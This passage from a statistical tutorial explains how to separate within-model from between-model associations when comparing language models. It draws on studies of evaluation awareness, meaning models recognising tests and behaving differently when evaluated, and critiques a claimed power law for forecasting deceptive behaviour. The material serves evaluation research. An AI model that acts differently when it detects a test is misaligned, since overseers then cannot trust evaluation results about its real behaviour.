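- behaviour = 16 − x in model C.

The common slope is −1, the same as b_W from centring. The constants absorb everything that stays the same within a model, including its size, its developer and its average feature strength. None of these can distort the slope, but the regression can't estimate their effects either, so it gives no b_B.

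A random-effects regression treats the constants as draws from a single bell-shaped distribution and estimates its spread, so it can also include terms such as b_B·m_j. But the usual version, with just one slope on x, assumes that the constants are unrelated to the feature. That is false here, because the constants rise from 4 to 10 to 16 as the average feature strength rises from 2 to 5 to 8.

The economist Yair Mundlak proposed a way round this in 1978. As Lee (1978) explains in *On the Issues of Fixed Effects vs. Random Effects Econometric Models*, Mundlak thought that the rules for choosing between fixed and random effects were arbitrary. The two methods gave different answers, he argued, because random-effects regressions ignored the correlation between the intercepts and the predictors. His device is to add each group's average as a predictor. A tutorial on the blog of the statistical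 software Stata writes the result as

y = x·β + (group average of x)·θ + group intercept + noise.

For the three models, β = −1 and θ = 2, so behaviour = 2m − x. The slope on x is the fixed-effects slope (only approximately in a logistic regression), and θ is the contextual effect. A test of whether θ is zero is also a test of Firebaugh's condition for estimating a within-model slope from averages. With only a few models, the interval for θ is usually wide, so a non-significant result is weak evidence that the within-model and between-model slopes are equal.

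Lee accepted that the distinction was arbitrary but thought that Mundlak's solution went too far. If the intercepts correlate with the predictor, the regression is missing a variable, but that variable need not be the group average. It might be the amount of safety training, which is only loosely related to average feature strength. Omitting safety training doesn't bias b_W, because the deviations within a model are unrelated to anything constant in that model. But b_B picks up the effect of safety training to the extent that safety training rises with average feature strength. Lee also pointed out that when the intercepts are unrelated to the predictor, random effects give a more precise slope because they also use the differences between groups.

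*From Packets to Patterns* (2026) applies Mundlak's device to features extracted from people's encrypted internet traffic. It uses the device because ordinary regressions mix differences between people with changes within each person, while fixed effects discard the differences between people. The same reason applies when comparing language models.

### Partial pooling

Suppose that ten models have an average within-model slope of 0.5 and that one of them has an estimated slope of 2. We could take the 2 at face value, or assume that all the models share a slope of 0.5. A regression with random slopes uses a weighted average of the two, which statisticians call partial pooling. The weight on the model's own estimate is

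w = (variance of true slopes) / (variance of true slopes + squared standard error of this estimate).

If the true slopes have a standard deviation of 0.5 and the model's estimate has a standard error of 0.5, then w = 0.5 and the pooled estimate is 1.25. If more prompts reduce the standard error to 0.1, w rises to 0.96 and the pooled estimate to 1.94. The less data a model has, the more its pooled estimate depends on the other models.

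*DEPART* (2026) compares 7 models on about 18 benchmarks in 54 languages. It uses multilevel regression because estimating each of the hundreds of model-language and model-benchmark combinations separately would fit noise. It also gives each model its own random slope for the number of pieces its tokenizer splits words into.

Partial pooling reduces the average error but treats an exceptional model's result as partly due to chance. That can be a drawback in safety research, where the exceptional model may be the one that matters most. Researchers can run more prompts on that model to check how much of its result is due to chance.

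### How noisy averages distort the between-model slope

The regression uses m_j, each model's observed average over a limited number of prompts. Grilli and Rampichini (2009), in *Measurement error in multilevel models with sample cluster means*, note that leaving out the group average can bias a regression, but including the sample average introduces measurement error.

Suppose that each model gets its own random sample of n prompts. Its observed average is then its true average plus a chance error. Let τ² be the variance of the true averages across models and σ² the variance of feature strength across prompts within a model. The chance errors have variance σ²/n, so the share of the variance in observed averages that reflects real differences is

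λ = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n).

This share is the reliability of the averages. Where models differ because of real differences in their averages, behaviour changes by b_B per unit. Where a model's observed average is high only because it happened to receive high-scoring prompts, its behaviour on those prompts changes by b_W per unit. With many models, the estimated between-model slope therefore tends to

λ·b_B + (1 − λ)·b_W.

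Asparouhov and Muthén give an equivalent formula, which they credit to a 2008 paper by Lüdtke and colleagues. The table below uses τ² = 0.1 and σ² = 1, with the slopes from the three-model example (b_B = 1 and b_W = −1).

| Prompts per model | Reliability λ | Estimated between-model slope tends to |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.33 | −0.33 |
| 20 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

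With 20 prompts, the estimate is a third of the true slope, and with five it has the wrong sign. If b_W and b_B were equal, there would be no bias at any sample size. Unlike this bias, the noise in behaviour discussed earlier weakens the correlation but doesn't change the slope.

Even a fairly high reliability can be a problem when there are many groups. Asparouhov and Muthén simulated 500 groups of 15 observations, for which the formula gives a reliability of about 0.93. The estimated slope was 0.94 instead of 1, and only 71 per cent of the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value. Their remedy, latent centring, treats each group's true average as an unknown and estimates it together with the slopes. This raised the share of intervals containing the true value to 96 per cent. With ten models, the interval for b_B would be so wide that a bias of 0.06 would hardly matter, and running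 more prompts is simpler than latent centring.

The calculation changes when all models receive the same prompts. Part of each prompt's score is then common to all the models, because some prompts are more test-like than others, and the rest is specific to one model. An unusually test-like set of prompts raises every model's average equally through the common part, so only the model-specific part creates chance differences between models. If that part accounts for a fifth of σ², 20 prompts give a reliability of 0.1/(0.1 + 0.2/20) = 0.91 instead of 0.67.

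If the researcher wants to draw conclusions only about those 20 prompts, the averages contain no sampling error and λ is 1. The slope then describes that set of prompts, and the models might rank differently on another set.

### When the average slope describes no single model

Suppose five models have a within-model slope of 0.8 and five have a slope of −0.4. The average slope, b_W, is 0.2, but no model has a slope near 0.2, and in half of them more of the feature goes with less of the behaviour. Reporting the standard deviation of the slopes, 0.6 in this case, would reveal this variation, which b_W alone would hide.

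In linguistics, for example, languages with more speakers tend to have more distinct sounds, and the trend looks very strong when researchers pool languages from around the world. Jäger (2026), in *Computational Typology*, shows that the trends within large regions, such as the Americas or Australia and Oceania, are weak, and are positive in some regions and negative in others.

Psychologists have studied this problem for longer, because they often want to know what happens within one person but have data on many people at one moment. In a 2004 manifesto, Peter Molenaar argued that psychology should return to studying individual people over time. Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus (2018), in *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research*, follow his argument that group results apply to individuals only if the process is ergodic, meaning that it works the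 same way in everyone and its average and variance stay constant over time. They illustrate the danger with the earlier example of typing speed and typos. A tutorial, *Accounting for Within- AND Between-Subject Effects* (2019), applies a regression with group-mean centring to that example and gets a between-person slope of −1.6 and a within-person slope of 1.4.

Fisher and colleagues also measured the gap in six datasets in which people answered the same questions, or had the same bodily measurements taken, many times. In one, 78 people, 43 of them with an anxiety or depressive disorder, rated their mood four times a day for about a month. The researchers calculated the correlation between depressed mood and worry across the group, using one rating from each person, and repeated this 78 times. They also calculated the correlation over time for each person separately.

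| Depressed mood and worry | Average correlation | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Across people, in 78 snapshots | 0.71 | 0.08 |
| Over time, in 78 people | 0.40 | 0.22 |

The individual correlations ranged from −0.11 to 0.89. For fear and avoidance, the averages were 0.46 across people and 0.23 over time. Some people showed no relationship, and *Person, Population, Mechanism*, a later review, notes that a few showed a negative one.

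Across all nine pairs of variables in the six data sets, the individual correlations were on average 2.84 times as spread out as the snapshot correlations. Fisher and colleagues treat this ratio as their main result, but it isn't the right measure of how much people differ, because the spread of the snapshots mostly reflects how precisely a correlation can be estimated from 78 people and would shrink with a larger group. A better standard is the spread that chance alone would produce among individuals. If everyone had a true correlation of 0.40 and gave about 130 ratings, the standard deviation of the individual correlations would be about 0.07. The observed standard deviation was three times that, and it barely changed when the researchers removed the carry-over from one rating to the next, so people did differ a great deal.

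The average correlations agreed in four of the nine comparisons and disagreed in the other five, so the two levels don't always conflict. *Ergodicity is sufficient but not necessary for group-to-individual generalizability*, by Adolf and Fried, also disputes that the condition is necessary, and the regression shows why this objection is right. Models with different average feature strengths don't all follow the same process, but if b_W equals b_B and the slopes don't vary across models, the slope between models is still correct for each model.

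MATILDA's *Intra-individual versus inter-individual variation* describes the snapshot correlation as a mix of the average within-person result and the between-person one. The formula for noisy averages implies the same, because with one observation per person, λ is the between-person share of the variance and the estimate equals the pooled slope. The correlation between people's long-run averages of depressed mood and worry was therefore probably higher than 0.71.

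### Thinking time and success on the same puzzles

In *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, Wang (2026) used Mundlak's device to compare people with reasoning models, which are language models that write out their reasoning before answering. Earlier work found that these models write more on problems that take people longer. Wang asked whether a longer attempt at a given problem is more likely to succeed.

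The main data were 4,091 attempts by people and 1,637 by six open models on 400 visual puzzles. Wang measured people's attempts in seconds and models' attempts in tokens, and took logarithms so that the slopes show relative differences. The regression groups attempts by puzzle. The within-puzzle slope compares successful and failed attempts at the same puzzle, and the between-puzzle slope compares puzzles with high and low success rates.

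| | Within a puzzle | Between puzzles | Contextual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.24 | −0.54 | −0.78 |
| Models | −0.23 | −1.21 | −0.98 |

People took about 27 per cent longer on successful attempts than on failed attempts at the same puzzle (e^0.24 = 1.27), but they took less time on puzzles with a higher success rate. These two relationships nearly cancel, so a simple comparison of all successes with all failures found almost no difference in time. Models' attempts were also shorter on puzzles with a higher success rate, but their successful attempts were about 21 per cent shorter than failed ones at the same puzzle.

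Wang's preferred estimate of the gap between the models' and the people's within-puzzle slopes is −0.66, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.81 to −0.50. It comes from a regression in which people and models share one fixed effect per puzzle. The separate estimates for the six models were all negative, ranging from −0.83 to −0.32. The −0.32 estimate is based on only four failed attempts, so partial pooling would pull it towards the others.

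The models' within-puzzle slope compares models that solved a puzzle with other models that failed it, because the data contain only one attempt per model at each puzzle. It can't show whether a given model writes more when it is about to fail, which would require many attempts by that model at each puzzle. The human data have a similar gap, because they don't record which attempts came from the same person. More persistent people might both take longer and solve more puzzles, even if no individual would do better by taking longer.

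In a second task, on relations between items, Wang fitted people and models separately and found that successful attempts were longer in both groups, with slopes of 0.42 for people and 0.31 for models. When both groups shared one effect per puzzle, the slope for models changed sign, to −0.50. There were 20,052 human attempts and only five to eight errors per model, so people's results largely determined the shared effects. If some puzzles are hard for models but easy for people, a shared effect doesn't adjust the models' slope for that difficulty. The regression at the start of this section similarly assumes that each prompt has the same effect for all models.

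### Why the within-model slope is still an association

Properties that stay constant within a model, such as size, developer and training recipe, cannot directly bias b_W. Differences between prompts can still bias it. For example, if dangerous requests both sound more like tests and get more refusals, b_W will be positive even if the "this is a test" direction has no effect on refusals.

Random prompt effects in the regression don't solve this problem, because they assume that a prompt's tendency to produce refusals is unrelated to its feature strength. Fixed prompt effects would remove any influence of a prompt that is the same in every model. The slope would then depend only on whether a model refuses a prompt more than usual, compared with the other models, when its feature strength on that prompt is also higher than usual. Often there is little such variation. In the three-model example,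 suppose that A, B and C received the same three prompts, and that the first prompt scores one unit below average in every model and the third scores one unit above. Any other property that rises or falls steadily across the prompts would fit the behaviour just as well as the feature does, and with fixed prompt effects the regression couldn't estimate b_W at all.

Even with plenty of variation, the slope could reflect another feature of the same model that responds to the same wording. Adding that feature to the regression helps only if the researcher has thought of it and can measure it, and the result may still be ambiguous. When Wang added the number of edits people made to the puzzle grid, the within-puzzle slope fell from 0.24 to 0.13, but the regression can't distinguish between two explanations for the drop. Extra time may lead to success partly by allowing more edits, in which case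 the edits are a mediator and the original slope is the better estimate of the total effect of time. Or persistent people may both make more edits and spend longer, in which case the smaller slope is closer to the truth.

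## Size, training and family as common causes

Models differ because their developers made different decisions about how many parameters to use, what text to train on, and how to make a text-predicting network into an assistant. In the first section's invented example, only the amount of safety material varied, and it was a common cause of feature strength and refusals. Real models differ in many ways at once, and researchers can adjust only for the differences they know about.

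### How one decision changes both measurements

Here are three decisions that could each produce a correlation between a "this is a test" feature and some behaviour:

- Size: feature strength ← number of parameters → behaviour
- Training data: feature strength ← documents about AI testing → behaviour
- Post-training: feature strength ← instruction tuning → behaviour

A larger network can represent more distinctions and is also better at most tasks. A model trained on many documents about AI testing may recognise tests more easily, and may also have learned from those documents how an AI is supposed to behave when tested. Post-training is everything developers do to a network after it has learned to continue text. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers. Developers often then add preference training, which teaches the model to favour better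 answers over worse ones, and reinforcement learning, which rewards success at tasks such as mathematics. "Instruction tuning" loosely refers to the parts of post-training that teach a model to follow requests.

Heidari and colleagues measured the same Olmo models after each training stage, so their results are a real example of the post-training diagram. The table gives the percentage of answers with any sign of test awareness.

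| Stage | Olmo3-7B | Olmo3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 3.73 | 3.37 |
| After preference training | 2.50 | 3.83 |
| Reasoning version | 3.23 | 6.10 |

The probe's AUROC also rose after supervised fine-tuning in both models, then stayed about the same. A plot of the base and fine-tuned checkpoints would therefore show feature and behaviour rising together. Yet in every checkpoint, the probe's score was as weakly linked to individual answers as in the finished models. A common cause would produce this pattern, but awareness was too rare for this to be strong evidence. The base models also answered directly, while the reasoning versions wrote out their thoughts first, which gave them more room to mention a test.

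"Family" isn't a single cause. It is a label for a developer's architecture, training text and habits, any of which could matter. Release date is another such label. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, describe how it misleads people who compare published models. Newer models need much less computing power to reach a given benchmark score, which might seem to be due to their newer architectures. But developers have also increasingly chosen training data that resembles the benchmarks:

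architecture ← release date → training data → benchmark score

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tried to remove this influence by fine-tuning every model on data relevant to the test before comparing them. König and colleagues point out that the comparison then measures how well each model adapts to the task rather than how capable its original training made it.

### What controlling for size leaves behind

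The usual remedy is a partial correlation. To control for size, a researcher predicts each model's feature strength from the logarithm of its parameter count, does the same for its behaviour, and correlates the two sets of prediction errors. With x for the feature, y for the behaviour and z for log size, the result is

partial correlation = (r_xy − r_xz·r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²)).

If model size has a correlation of 0.8 with the feature and 0.75 with the behaviour, size alone would produce a correlation of 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6 between the feature and the behaviour. If the observed correlation is also 0.6, the partial correlation controlling for size is zero.

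Controlling for size doesn't control for instruction tuning, because the base and tuned versions of a model have the same number of parameters. Suppose a study compares base and tuned models with 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters. Each tenfold increase in size adds 1 unit to the feature and 10 percentage points to the rate of the behaviour. Tuning adds 1 unit and 20 points, and the feature has no effect on the behaviour. The correlation across the six models is 0.94. After controlling for size, every tuned model is half a unit and 10 points above the values predicted from its size, and every base model is the same amount below. The partial correlation is exactly 1, so controlling for size has made a spurious relationship look stronger.

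Adding a yes-or-no term for tuning would fix this example. It would work less well with real models, because developers tune them in different ways and a yes-or-no term would not capture the differences.

Family fixed effects work like the model fixed effects of the previous section, but they apply to families instead of individual models. Subtracting each family's averages removes anything that is the same throughout a family, including details of the training data that the developer never published. Differences between models in the same family, such as size and tuning, remain and still need their own terms in the regression. A family with only one model in the study contributes nothing, since subtracting its average leaves zero.

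Adding more controls can also make an estimate worse. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the "this is a test" feature leads models to refuse requests, and it does so in this way:

internal feature → written remark about being tested → refusal

The remark is a mediator, so controlling for how often each model makes such remarks would remove the effect the researcher is looking for. Size can't mediate between a feature and a behaviour, because changing a feature in a finished model doesn't change its number of parameters. But if the question is how size affects refusals, the feature may be a mediator, and the researcher shouldn't control for it. Benchmark scores are harder to classify. A high score may reflect training that improves everything, which is a reason to control for the score, or the feature may raise the score by making the model more careful when it recognises a test.

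A forecast can succeed whatever the reason for the correlation, so it doesn't require these controls. A partial correlation that controls for size is still useful because it indicates whether the feature adds anything to a forecast from size alone. If the feature adds nothing, a developer can forecast from the parameter count without running the probe.

No regression can control for a cause nobody has measured. In *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022) adjusted for the common causes they could observe in training text, but they call unobserved ones "the Achilles heel of most non-experimental studies". They suggest a sensitivity analysis, which calculates how strong a hidden cause would have to be to explain away a result. Unmeasured causes are a serious problem for language models because developers often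 keep their training data mix secret even when they publish the weights.

### Which models get studied

Researchers mostly study models that are well known and free to download. This can create a correlation that doesn't exist among all models. Suppose that half of all models are good at recognising tests, half are hard to mislead, and the two properties are unrelated. If a model becomes well known when it has at least one of them, the models with neither disappear from view:

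good at recognising tests → well known ← hard to mislead

Three equally common types remain: models with both properties, models with only the first, and models with only the second. Among these, the correlation between the properties is −0.5, because a well-known model that lacks one must have the other. Statisticians call a variable like fame, which both properties affect, a collider. Selecting models on a collider has much the same effect as controlling for it.

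If a model's fame depended only on its ability to recognise tests, selection would narrow the range of models and probably weaken a real correlation, but it wouldn't create a false one. Nobody can easily check which kind of selection occurred, because abandoned models are not available for comparison.

Researchers also choose which models to include. Nayan and colleagues analysed internal features mainly in Gemma models, because suitable tools already existed for them. That limits how far the results generalise but doesn't favour any particular answer. Leaving out models because their results look odd is riskier, and it affected the best-known claim about evaluation awareness, which is a model's ability to tell tests from real use.

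### A power law over four families

Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, report that evaluation awareness grows with model size according to a power law, so each doubling of size multiplies it by the same factor. They compared 15 models from four families, with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters, and argue that the law can be used to forecast deceptive behaviour in larger models. For each model, they extracted a "this is a test" direction at every layer and tested it on 400 benchmark prompts. They plotted how far the best layer's AUROC was from 0.5, in either direction.

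On this measure, an AUROC of 0.3 counts as much as 0.7, although at 0.3 the probe tends to score ordinary prompts as more test-like than the tests. This alone can produce a trend. Suppose that AUROC ranges from 0.40 to 0.62 across a small model's layers and from 0.25 to 0.60 across a large model's. The highest AUROC is slightly lower in the large model, but the greatest distance from 0.5 more than doubles, from 0.12 to 0.25, entirely because of a layer where the probe gets the order wrong.

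One argument for counting reversed probes is that if tests and ordinary prompts get clearly different scores, the activations contain some difference between them, whichever group scores higher. But the researchers built the direction from labelled pairs of texts, so they knew which way it should point. When the order reverses on a benchmark, the probe may be picking up something else, such as length or layout. Reporting the best layer also favours deeper models, as explained earlier. With 400 prompts, however, this adds only about 0.02 to the gap between a 16-layer and an 80-layer model, which is too little to explain a large trend.

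A bigger problem is that size and family are closely linked in the models studied. Apart from Qwen models, which the researchers left out of the main analysis, the paper names only ten: five sizes of Gemma 3, two each of Phi-3 and Llama 3.1, and one GPT-OSS model. All those with fewer than 3 billion parameters are Gemma models, and the only one with more than 27 billion is a Llama. A difference between Llama and Gemma could therefore look like an effect of size. Gemma 3 is the only family with enough models to show a trend of its own, and its largest model was an outlier.

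The researchers excluded Qwen models partly because earlier work suggested that their training data included benchmark questions, and partly because of their "anomalous awareness patterns". The appendix shows that awareness did not increase with size in these models. The first reason could justify excluding them, but the second amounts to removing a family because it doesn't fit the law.

The paper gives no exponent or margin of error for the power law. The law also can't hold indefinitely, because an AUROC can't differ from chance by more than 0.5.

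### What happens within each family

In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) repeated the test with more sizes per family, including the Qwen models. Manek used the same kind of direction and the same benchmark, and also asked each model directly whether each prompt came from a test or from real use. The table lists results from the smallest model in each family to the largest.

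| Family | Parameters (billions) | Best probe AUROC | Correct when asked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7, 14, 32 | 0.71, 0.79, 0.79, 0.69, 0.75, 0.73 | 56, 49, 48, 59, 62, 59 |
| Gemma 2 | 2, 9, 27 | 0.76, 0.66, 0.59 | 77, 61, 51 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1, 3 | 0.87, 0.69 | 51, 52 |

AUROC does not rise steadily with model size in any family. In Qwen it rises, falls and then partly recovers, and in Gemma it falls by 0.17. With 400 prompts, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.7 is about 0.026, so Gemma's fall is too large for the choice of prompts to explain. A line fitted to all 11 models falls by about 0.07 for each tenfold increase in size, but with so few models the slope is not significant.

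Manek checked whether Qwen had seen the benchmark in training by giving each model the first 60 per cent of a question and comparing its continuation with the real one. The overlap was low in every family. Manek also measured how well each model predicted the benchmark's text compared with similar text. All the models predicted the benchmark's text less well, whereas memorisation would have improved their predictions. The models may still have been trained on a lot of text about AI testing in general.

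These results undermine a universal power law, but they don't establish that awareness falls with size. Manek kept each model's highest AUROC instead of the one furthest from 0.5, and counted ordinary prompts as the positive class even though the direction pointed towards tests. The two studies could therefore get different trends from identical activations. The best layer also moved, from close to the end of the network in Qwen models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters to the first few layers in those with 14 and 32 billion. The outlying Gemma model in the earlier study peaked at layer 3. A network has done little processing in its first few layers, so a probe there may respond mostly to vocabulary or layout. Comparing it with a probe at the end of a smaller model may mean comparing two different features.

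Family fixed effects adjust for differences between families' averages, but not for differences in the correlation within each family. In Manek's data, the correlation between the probe's AUROC and the model's accuracy when asked is −0.09 across all 11 models, and 0.29 after subtracting each family's averages. But it is −0.73 among the Qwen models and almost exactly 1 among the three Gemma models, so neither overall figure describes either family. König and colleagues call this a fundamental tension in comparing published models, because pooling families gives more data but averages over real differences between them, while estimating each family separately requires more models than most families have.

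### Instruction tuning and one strong link

The 37 models that Nayan and colleagues studied include many pairs of base and tuned versions. The two models in a pair share their size, architecture and original training, so comparing them controls for all three. The researchers asked each model to judge whether each of 500 conversations was a test. The best model, Qwen3-14B, reached an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people, and 24 of the 37 did better than chance.

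A tenfold increase in model size went with an increase of only about 0.07. Instruction tuning added between 0.05 and 0.17, about as much as making a model 5 to 270 times larger would add on that trend. Letting Qwen3 models reason before answering made almost no difference. The effect of tuning may be partly superficial, since a tuned model is better at understanding any question, including one about tests, and at answering it in the required form.

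To be a common cause, tuning would also have to strengthen the internal feature. In the paper's 11 pairs of base and tuned models, tuning had no consistent effect on probe scores. The best layer's AUROC rose in four pairs and fell in seven, and the average change was close to zero. So tuning raised both the probe score and the behavioural measure in the Olmo models, but only the behavioural measure in this larger set. This may be one reason the probe scores did not predict the models' judgements.

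The researchers checked whether size could explain the study's one significant correlation, the −0.79 between a model's skill at recognising tests and how much its answers changed when a harmful request was reframed. The partial correlation was −0.77 after controlling for the logarithm of the parameter count. Leaving out the base models instead gave a correlation of −0.74. Size alone is therefore unlikely to explain the result, as is the difference between base and tuned models.

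However, the study made these adjustments separately and reports none for family. Developers who tune their models thoroughly might make them both good at judging conversations and hard to mislead. The study also counts Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off as separate models, although both use the same weights, which gives that family extra influence on the result.

The formula for partial correlations implies that a single hidden cause would reduce the correlation of −0.79 to zero only if its own correlations with the two behaviours multiplied to −0.79. If they were equally strong, each would have to be about 0.89 in size. Most variables are unlikely to correlate that strongly with both behaviours, but differences between the seven families could, and a regression with family fixed effects would show whether they do. Choosing well-known models probably didn't produce the correlation. If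 models became well known for being either good at recognising tests or hard to mislead, choosing them would tend to weaken the link that the study found.

Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026), in *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, held size fixed by following one 32-billion-parameter model through its training. They gave each checkpoint the same 444 prompts, mostly harmful requests, eight times each, and counted how often its written reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test. Such remarks were rare at the end of the original training (about 1.2 per cent), became common with supervised fine-tuning, dropped sharply after preference training, and rose by about half on average during reinforcement learning. Controlling for parameter count would remove none of this variation, because every checkpoint was the same size.

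They traced part of it to the training data, using 6,735 prompts that appear in two of the training sets. In supervised fine-tuning, 21 per cent of the answers that the model learned to imitate contained remarks about testing. In preference training, 8 per cent of the preferred answers and 1.6 per cent of the rejected ones did. If preference training only taught the model to be more like the preferred answers and less like the rejected ones, remarks should have become more common. The researchers suggest that remarks became less common because most of the preferred answers contained none. Heidari and colleagues found no such fall in their 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, but they used an honesty benchmark instead of harmful requests.

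DeepSeek-R1 generated the answers used in Olmo's supervised fine-tuning, and two Qwen3 models generated those used in its preference training. Olmo may therefore have learned some of its remarks about testing from DeepSeek, so a family fixed effect for Olmo wouldn't fully separate it from other families.

### An earlier search for measures that predict accuracy

Researchers who study why neural networks work on new data had met these problems some years earlier. Two networks that get nearly all their training examples right can still differ in how many mistakes they make on new ones. A generalisation measure is a number, usually calculated from the trained network's weights, that is meant to predict this difference. Jiang and colleagues tested many such measures in a large 2019 study, *Fantastic generalization measures and where to find them*. They hoped to get closer to causes than a plain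 correlation could, so they changed particular training settings, checked whether the measure and the errors changed in the same direction, and averaged the results over many experiments.

Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, objected to the averaging, because a measure can do well on average while failing every time one particular setting changes. They tested 24 measures on more than 1.6 million pairs of experiments and judged each measure by its worst case. Every measure always predicted the wrong direction for at least one change of setting. Most measures did well with changes in the amount of training data, but all of them did poorly with changes in width and depth.

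They use a simple classifier, the support vector machine, to explain how a measure can predict errors without affecting them. It adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a weight, and answers yes if the total is positive. Doubling all the weights doubles their overall size but changes no answers. Yet the size of the weights after training can still predict errors, because both depend on how close together the two classes of data lie:

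size of weights ← gap between the classes → errors on new data

A narrow gap makes the trained weights larger and mistakes more likely. Larger weights therefore predict more mistakes, as long as nobody changes the weights after training.

In *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*, Martin and Mahoney (2021) found that the direction of a relationship could depend on which networks they grouped together. The contest asked people to predict the accuracy of about 150 image classifiers, grouped by depth. Within a group, the networks differed only in settings such as batch size and dropout. Martin and Mahoney calculated two statistics from the weights: the spectral norm, which measures how much a layer can stretch its input, and an exponent, alpha, which describes how the layer's stretching is distributed across directions.

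| Second contest task | Within groups of equal depth | All networks together |
|---|---|---|
| Larger spectral norm | Higher accuracy | Lower accuracy |
| Larger alpha | Lower accuracy | Higher accuracy |

In this task, depth affected both the statistics and the accuracy enough to reverse the relationships. There was no reversal in the other task, and some of the trends within groups were weak. Traditional theory predicts that networks with smaller norms are more accurate, and the second task seemed to confirm this only when all the networks were pooled. The pooled trend could have helped someone choose between depths, but it would have misled anyone adjusting the dropout of a network whose depth was fixed.

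The reversal disappeared when Martin and Mahoney used an older measure that multiplies alpha by the logarithm of a quantity closely related to the norm. They argue that this explains why the older measure had worked well on a wide range of published networks. The explanation is plausible, but they arrived at it after seeing the data from a single contest.

Later work has made weight-based measures look even less reliable. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position* (unrelated to the paper of the same name on human tests), trained one image classifier on growing amounts of data and tracked its path norm, a measure of the size of its weights. With one common training algorithm, the path norm fell steadily as the data increased, but with another it started about a million times smaller and followed no steady trend. Cutting the second algorithm's learning rate to a tenth made the path norm large again,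 and it then fell by four orders of magnitude. The classifier's accuracy on new data hardly changed. Across networks trained in different ways, such a measure could correlate much more closely with the training settings than with the behaviour.

Zhang and Louis want anyone who proposes a new measure to test it this way. Researchers who study features in language models could do the same with checkpoints that behave alike but were trained with different settings. If feature strength differs a lot between these checkpoints, much of a correlation across published models may come from how developers happened to train them.

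## How much evidence a handful of related models supplies

Most studies that compare models include only a few, and many of those are related to each other, which is a problem even when a study controls for common causes. The questionnaire study by Hsu and colleagues is useful for working out how much this weakens the evidence, because it covers 14 models from two families, reports its results in detail and discusses its limits carefully.

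### Fourteen models and sixteen traits

Hsu and colleagues used answers from students who had completed seven questionnaires on subjects such as empathy, loneliness and life satisfaction. Together, the questionnaires had 114 questions and measured 16 traits. The researchers gave a model one student's answers to one questionnaire and had it answer the other six as that student, one question at a time. They repeated this with each of the seven questionnaires in the prompt.

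The behaviour measure, called amplification, is based on the correlation across students between their real scores on one trait and the model's answers for another, calculated for each pair of traits. Amplification is the slope of these correlations against the human ones, so it exceeds 1 when a model exaggerates the human pattern.

The feature number comes from a different set of prompts. To find a direction for empathic concern, for example, the researchers wrote profiles with the maximum answer to every empathic-concern question and random answers to all the others, then had the model reply to open questions such as how it spends a weekend. They averaged the activations over 200 replies and subtracted the average for profiles with the minimum answers to those questions. The geometry score is the correlation, over all 120 pairs of traits, between the cosine of the two traits' directions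 and the correlation between those traits in people.

The models are Qwen 2.5 in four sizes and Llama 3 in three, each in a base and an instruction-tuned ("instruct") version. The paper gives both numbers for these six:

| Model | Geometry score | Amplification slope |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 14B Instruct | 0.66 | 1.53 |
| Qwen 7B Instruct | 0.42 | 1.41 |
| Llama 8B Instruct | 0.37 | 1.35 |
| Qwen 3B Instruct | 0.03 | 0.64 |
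| Qwen 14B Base | 0.13 | 1.28 |
| Llama 8B Base | −0.06 | 1.00 |

Across all 14 models, the correlation between geometry and amplification is 0.68 (p = 0.008). But only the three large instruct models have substantial geometry scores. The average score over all 14 is 0.115, so the other eleven average about 0.01. The three have an average slope of 1.43, and the published figures imply about 0.7 for the rest. The correlation is therefore close to comparing three models with eleven. Some of the low scores may also reflect poor measurement, because the directions were less reliable in the smaller models.

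The correlation between geometry score and amplification slope is 0.90 among the seven instruct models and 0.17 among the seven base models, whose geometry scores hardly vary. Across both groups, it is 0.69 after controlling for size and 0.55 after also controlling for instruction tuning. Among the instruct models, the logarithm of the parameter count has a correlation of 0.92 with the slope, so geometry predicts their amplification no better than size does.

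An earlier conference abstract by Hsu and colleagues said that geometry predicted amplification "independent of model size". The later version drops that phrase and calls geometry and amplification "associated". It also includes a caveat about mediation and calls the steering experiments exploratory. One reason for this caution is that Qwen 14B Base amplifies the human pattern with almost no geometry.

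### The interval around a correlation

A correlation from a few models is imprecise even if the models are unrelated. The usual way to calculate its margin of error is to convert r to

z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)),

which is roughly normal with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3) for n models. For r = 0.68 and n = 14, z is 0.83 and its standard error is 0.30. The 95% interval for z runs from 0.24 to 1.42, which converts back to correlations of 0.23 and 0.89.

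| Models | Correlation | 95% interval if the models are independent |
|---|---|---|
| All 14 | 0.68 | 0.23 to 0.89 |
| 7 instruct | 0.90 | 0.46 to 0.99 |
| 7 base | 0.17 | −0.67 to 0.82 |

Geometry would account for 5 per cent of the variance in amplification at the bottom of the first interval and 79 per cent at the top. Hsu and colleagues got a similar interval, 0.19 to 0.87, by resampling models. The intervals for the instruct and base models overlap widely, and the difference between the two correlations is not significant (p = 0.064), so the study can't establish that geometry matters more in instruct models.

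### What kinship costs

Related models supply less evidence than the same number of unrelated ones because they can repeat the same coincidence. Suppose one family has strong geometry and, for unrelated reasons, high amplification. Eight models from that family will produce eight points in the same corner of the graph, all from one coincidence.

The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how alike two models from the same family are on some quantity. If there are several families of m models each, and the feature and the behaviour are truly unrelated, their sample correlation varies about as much as it would with

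effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)·ρ_feature·ρ_behaviour)

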